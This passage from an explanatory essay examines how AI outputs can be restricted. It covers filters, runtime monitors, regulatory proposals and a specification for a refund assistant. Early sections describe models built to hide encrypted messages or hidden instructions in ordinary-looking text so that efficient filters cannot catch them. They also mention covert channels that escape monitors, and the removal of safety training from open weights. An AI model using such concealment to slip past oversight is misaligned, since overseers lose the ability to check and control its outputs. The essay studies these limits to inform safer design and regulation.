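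One such puzzle requires the solver to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The only known way to do this without the primes is to square a number t times, keeping the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. Somebody who knows the primes can take a shortcut and lock the message in moments. Cryptographers believe that no similar shortcut exists without the primes, but nobody has proved it.

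Ball and colleagues use this puzzle to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A modified model picks its tokens with a locked message instead of random numbers. The locked message looks random, so the text looks like the original model's. They prove that no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if it runs for longer than the model. Yet they define harm by the message inside, so the modified model's outputs count as harmful and the original model's as harmless.

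One objection is that no reader could open these messages either, because Ball and colleagues set t so high that opening one takes far longer than any efficient program could run. They leave the judgement of harm to an "oracle", which stands for the outside world and doesn't have to be a program. A customer reading a note from the shop doesn't have the oracle's power. The proof shows that no efficient filter works for every model and every definition of harm, but not that the filter on a particular chatbot must fail.

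Ball and colleagues also prove a version for prompts. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the hidden instructions, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it. This version is closer to practice, since companies want filters that cost far less to run than the model. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct behave in a contrived way, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that seemed contrived before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

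In one of their examples, which involves no cryptography, an AI system writes a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. Every sentence may look reasonable, and the harm appears only when the company follows the plan. A filter would have to predict the plan's consequences, which may be harder than writing it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters which see only a model's prompts and outputs can't make it safe. This conclusion is broader than their theorems, which concern specially constructed models. It also doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's activations. But a shop that uses a model through an online service normally can't access its activations, so it can filter only the text.

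### Stopping an action instead of judging a text

A monitor can let a script run and stop it if it tries to delete a file, without having to predict whether it will. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list of harmful actions, such a monitor can block every action on the list and never stop a script that wouldn't have taken one. No filter can do the same for every possible script by reading it in advance.

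Using a monitor to block harmful actions requires the developer to name those actions, and the monitor to observe every action and be able to stop it. Lampson's covert channels show that a program can have effects nobody thought to observe. The monitor also doesn't undo earlier steps. If a script renames 500 files before the monitor blocks it from deleting one, the files stay renamed.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and stop it. These rules are safety properties, which forbid something bad from ever happening. As Basin (2012) summarizes, the record of a system's actions must be enough to determine whether the system has followed the rule, and once the rule is broken, no later action can make the record comply. "Never refund more than 200 euros" and "never email an outsider after reading a confidential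 file" both meet these conditions.

A monitor that can only stop the assistant can't enforce some reasonable rules. If the shop requires the assistant to answer every complaint eventually, the monitor can never detect a violation, because the assistant could still answer later. A two-day deadline would make violations detectable, but stopping the assistant wouldn't get the complaint answered on time. A monitor that can also add actions could send a standard reply before the deadline.

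A monitor can also be unable to check rules about fairness. Suppose the shop doesn't want refunds to depend on a customer's district. To check this for one complaint, a monitor would have to know what the assistant would have decided if the same customer lived elsewhere. As Schneider points out, watching a program run doesn't show how else it could have run.

Monitors also lose their advantage when the harm is in what a text says. The shop's monitor can detect that the assistant is about to send a note and can stop it, but to decide whether to do so, it has to judge what the note means, just as a filter would. Amer and colleagues prove that if no program can decide whether a text is forbidden, no monitor can flawlessly enforce a ban on delivering forbidden texts. The same problem arises when a script only writes a file but the danger is in the file's contents.

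When another program receives the text, the developer can often check that program's actions instead of the text itself. For example, the assistant may write any script, and a monitor checks each file and network operation as the script runs. No comparable check is available for a person who reads the text, so if a note gives a customer bad advice about rewiring a lamp, no monitor can stop the customer from following it.

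## Writing output restrictions into rules for developers

A developer can promise that a refund assistant will never pay out more than 200 euros, but not that customers will act sensibly on its notes. Several proposals for regulating advanced AI would require developers to state such limits in advance and show that their systems stay within them. Most of these proposals limit what a system can do or the effects it may cause, though some recent laws directly prohibit specific outputs.

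### What the proposals limit

*A Narrow Path* is a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. ControlAI, the campaign group behind it, also published *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief on how a national regulator could work. Companies would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and further licences would cover large data centres and applications of licensed models. Some prohibitions would apply even below these thresholds, including one on "unbounded AIs", which are systems that lack a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. For this prohibition, it must explain why the AI won't use "the capabilities of concern".

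The plan therefore mainly limits capabilities, but a system's outputs can be part of the evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), Miotti, who co-wrote the plan, gives the example of a neural network that looks for cancer in scans. Its developer can be fairly confident that it won't hack anything, because it has seen only medical images, can output only text, and has no access to anything that runs code. Another example is AlphaFold, which outputs only predictions of protein shapes.

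The output limit adds little safety in the first example. A chatbot also outputs only text, and that text can be a working program. The scanner seems safe because its training is narrow and nothing executes what it writes.

Miotti also thinks developers could put bounds on general systems, and would let them choose the method. One suggestion in the Future of Life Institute interview is to show that a model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model hasn't worked out chemistry from other text. A content filter might also qualify if it reliably blocked instructions for weapons, but ControlAI's brief doesn't state how reliable it would have to be.

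*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limits on computation to prevent systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Companies could still build "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or has them only to a modest degree. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* adds that autonomous systems need guarantees that limit their scope of action, each consisting of a probability and a reason to believe it. These guarantees restrict a system's effects. Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually prove them mathematically, starting with short programs and the software wrapped around a model. The refund assistant's payment program is about the right size for such a proof.

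One of Aguirre's computation limits is close to an output restriction. Keep The Future Human describes chips that would run a model only for a licensed amount of time, arithmetic or possibly tokens, after which the user would need new permission. If the model had a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a licence for a million tokens would cap its total output at about 17 million bits of information. The licence would also cap the length of any loop, but it wouldn't restrict the content of any single output.

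The approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* limits a system's effects on its surroundings. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI* lists its three parts as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings, the specification states which changes are acceptable, and the verifier checks a proof that the system causes only those changes. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a programme to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep an AI agent within agreed specifications for a given application. The programme aims to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain.

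The world model for refunds could be little more than the payment program and the order records, but for the note it would have to include the customer. The post *bounded ai might be viable* also proposes limiting effects, by confining a system's large effects to a chosen domain and constraining them within it.

An output restriction can support any of these proposals, but it isn't what they ultimately require. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer could make: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a system couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. The refund schema can't support that claim, because the model behind it can do much more in other settings. It supports a control argument, in which the developer claims that the measures around the model prevent the outcome.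 That argument fails if somebody removes those measures.

### The case for rules based on purpose

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems largely by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness is "high-risk" and has to meet many requirements, while one that handles refunds for lamps normally isn't. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

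There is good reason for rules to depend on what a system is used for and not only on what it can output. A bank and a lamp shop could use the same model with the same schema of "approve", "deny" and "escalate", but a wrong "deny" from the bank could lead to someone losing their home. A rule about outputs alone would treat both systems the same. The bank also knows what it is using the system for, which the company that trained the model may not.

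Rules about use can also cost less to comply with than rules about models. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) argues that licensing AI would be impractical and would hurt competition, and favours technical and behavioural standards enforced by a dedicated regulator. A small company could probably afford to show that its refund software meets such a standard, but it couldn't assess everything the underlying model can do.

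Rules based on intended purpose are weak because the provider declares the purpose and a user can ignore it. A fraudster, for example, can use a sales tool to compile a list of targets despite its instructions. The approach suits general-purpose models especially badly, so the AI Act has separate rules for them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The two sets of rules don't always match. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of AI systems, which leaves gaps for the models themselves. The European Commission has tried to close one gap by interpreting the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its infrastructure.

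The Future of Life Institute recommends that the US oversee the most advanced general systems according to their capabilities and make developers prove that a system is suitable for release. This approach makes sense for dangers that don't depend on a system's declared purpose, such as help with a biological weapon. For systems that handle refunds or loans, the purpose seems a better guide to how strict the rules should be. Restricting a system's output is one way for a developer to meet those rules.

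### Laws that name outputs

From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery of people who haven't consented to it. These bans define the forbidden output mainly by what it shows. This approach suits material that is harmful whatever the task, because a provider can't escape the ban by declaring a harmless purpose.

A filter for such images has to judge meaning, so it will make mistakes. Consent isn't visible in an image, so the ban on intimate imagery could apply to one of two identical images and not the other. A provider could avoid part of the problem by blocking more images, such as every sexual image of a recognisable person, but it would then also block some lawful ones.

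Other content rules are harder to define. The World Economic Forum (2025) discusses "red lines", meaning behaviour that AI systems must never show, and notes that there is no universal agreement on what counts as discrimination. Protected groups vary between countries and uses. Somebody has to choose a definition of discrimination before a developer can measure how often a filter misses discriminatory text.

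China has attached numbers to its content rules. In 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The document lists 31 risks, ranging from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets, and requires providers to test their services with three sets of questions:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn | Required result |
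|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the generated content | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025, so a provider should check there for the figures now in force.

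The third test is a sensible addition, because a model could pass the second by refusing everything. But the numbers are weak evidence of safety. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the true rate for that bank of questions probably lies between 88% and 92%. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six. A model can also do well on 2,000 prepared questions but badly on what people actually ask, particularly if its developer has trained it on questions like the prepared ones.

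### What a developer can demonstrate

The strongest evidence is available for restrictions on form. Suppose a software company sells the refund assistant to shops. The company can compile the schema into a finite automaton, build a second automaton from the plain list of permitted outputs, and use a standard algorithm to check whether the two accept exactly the same strings. A match proves that the compiled schema is correct, but not that the program using it is. The company can verify that program too, or write a final check short enough for another programmer to read in a few minutes. Amer and colleagues point out that their impossibility results don't rule out proofs about particular programs, and mention a verified operating-system kernel as an example.

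Such a proof also avoids a common weakness of tests. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a company asks a model a set of questions and releases it if the share of unsafe answers is low enough. These tests can reveal problems, but finding no unsafe answers provides very little confidence that the model is safe, because users may try other prompts or build software that calls the model repeatedly in ways nobody tested. The final check works the same way for every prompt, so the company doesn't have to anticipate which prompts users will try.

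For a restriction on actions, the company has to show that every listed action passes through the check. Security engineers call this complete mediation. In the case of refunds, it could do the following:

1. List every route by which an output could move money, including the payment program, the order database and the screen where employees approve refunds.
2. Give only the payment program the credentials that the bank requires.
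3. Ask testers to try to pay a refund without going through the program.
4. Compare the bank statement with the program's log every day, and investigate any payment without a matching entry.

The second step can support a proof, but only for the routes on the list. If the company missed a route, the fourth step can reveal it only after somebody has used it.

For content, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "the system never outputs X" with a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, since no filter can enforce some rules about meaning exactly. The company might promise that at most 1 in 10,000 notes on ordinary complaints will offer something the shop can't deliver. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding no bad note in a random sample of n would be

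(1 − p)^n.

For p = 1/10,000, this falls to 5% at about n = 30,000, so the company needs to review about 30,000 notes and find no bad ones to support the promise with 95% confidence. At ten seconds per note, the review would take about 83 hours. If reviewers miss half the bad notes, the same result supports only a rate of at most 2 in 10,000.

How people use the system matters as much as the sample size. If the company tested in spring and the shop starts selling electric heaters in autumn, complaints will change, and the rate measured in spring may no longer hold.

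An adversary is harder to describe. A useful description would include the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts, and whether the attacker knows how the filter works. The company could hire 20 testers for 40 hours each and report that none found a reliable way past the filter. That result applies to people with similar skills and budgets, and doesn't give the probability that a better attacker would succeed. The shop can make the description more realistic by limiting attempts, for example to three complaints per order.

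Amer and colleagues also want developers to report a restriction's downsides, because blocking a permitted output can do harm too. Suppose the shop's filter blocks all advice about electrical repairs, to keep the assistant from telling customers to rewire lamps. It might also block a note telling a customer to unplug a lamp with a damaged cable. A blocking rate alone wouldn't show this, so somebody has to read a sample of the blocked notes.

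### Who can keep the promise

Masks, action checks and filters are programs that run alongside a model and are separate from its weights. A company that offers a model only through its own online service can apply its filters to every request. If it publishes the weights, anybody with suitable hardware can run the model without the filters.

Safety training changes the weights, but people can undo it with further training. *Keep The Future Human* notes that users can, and generally do, remove most safety measures from open models. It recommends strong restrictions on the release of powerful systems. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that regulation which centralises power in the name of safety could do great damage. It argues that open models let more people help identify and counter threats.

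How much released weights matter depends on whom the restriction is supposed to stop. The shop wants to limit its own refunds, so it will keep the payment check whether it rents the model or downloads it. Having the weights may help, because the shop could then add a probe that reads the model's activations. A restriction on weapons instructions is meant to stop the user, so nobody is left to enforce it if the user also runs the software. A law that requires filters can still bind companies that offer the model as a service, but it can't attach a filter to published weights.

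For models with open weights, Miotti's approach of limiting capabilities has an advantage over output restrictions. If a model has never learned chemistry, everyone who downloads it gets a model that lacks that knowledge, at least until somebody trains it further.

Even a company that keeps its weights private can't vouch for everything other businesses build with its model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects safety cases from companies that develop the most advanced models and explicitly excludes downstream developers, who build products on those models. So the model company's safety case would not cover the payment program.

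The shop can also break a promise without changing the system's outputs. Suppose it starts sending every "deny" to a database of suspected fraudsters that lenders consult. The outputs still fit the schema and pass every test, but a wrong decision about a lamp could now lead a lender to refuse a customer a loan. Under the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The application licence in ControlAI's brief might not cover the change, because approval is automatic for applications that don't significantly upgrade a model's capabilities, and this change doesn't make the model more capable.

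### A specification for the refund assistant

A specification can put each of these promises in its own clause. In this draft, the developer is the software company, which rents its model from an AI company and sells the finished assistant to the shop. The numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Status | Evidence or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the 203 permitted combinations of decision and amount take effect. | Provable | A final check compares every output with the list. |
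| 2. No refund exceeds 200 euros or the price of the order. | Provable | The order record has to be correct. |
| 3. Refunds stay within the shop's daily limit. | Provable | The program has to handle one request at a time. |
| 4. Every refund passes through the payment program. | Provable for known routes | Only this program has the bank credentials. |
| 5. Notes reveal nothing from other customers' records. | Provable | The assistant never receives those records. |
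| 6. On ordinary complaints, at most 1 note in 10,000 makes a promise the shop can't keep. | Measurable | A random sample of 30,000 notes contains no such promise. |
| 7. Twenty testers with 40 hours each find no reliable way past the filter. | Measurable | The result doesn't cover more capable attackers. |
| 8. The filter blocks at most 1 in 200 acceptable notes. | Measurable | Employees review a sample of all notes, including blocked ones. |
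| 9. At least 97% of decisions follow the refund policy. | Measurable | Employees judge a sample without seeing the assistant's decisions. |
| 10. An employee can overrule any decision and suspend the assistant. | Partly outside the developer's control | The developer can build the controls, but the shop has to provide the staff. |
| 11. The shop connects the decisions to no other program. | Outside the developer's control | A contract can forbid it, but the developer may never find out. |
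| 12. Customers don't come to harm by following a note. | Outside the developer's control | Clauses 6 to 8 can only reduce the risk. |

Clause 5 is provable only because it restricts what the assistant receives. If the assistant could see every customer's record, the developer would need a filter to catch leaks, and the clause would be measurable at best. To keep the clause provable, the shop also has to delete each conversation before the assistant handles the next complaint. The clause covers only the shop's records because a customer can still type a neighbour's address into a complaint and get it back in the note.

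The provable clauses depend on the software around the model, so they hold for any model, but clauses 6 to 9 hold only for the model and filter that the developer tested. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the developer has to repeat the measurements each time. The contract with the AI company should require notice before a change, and the shop could have employees approve all notes until the new results are in.

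Clause 10 should require more than an approval button. Amer and colleagues argue that a human approval step is responsible oversight only if the person has enough information, time and authority to refuse. An employee who has to approve 400 refunds an hour has nine seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The shop could instead send that employee only the escalated complaints and a random sample of the rest, with the order record attached, and let the employee switch the assistant off without asking a manager.
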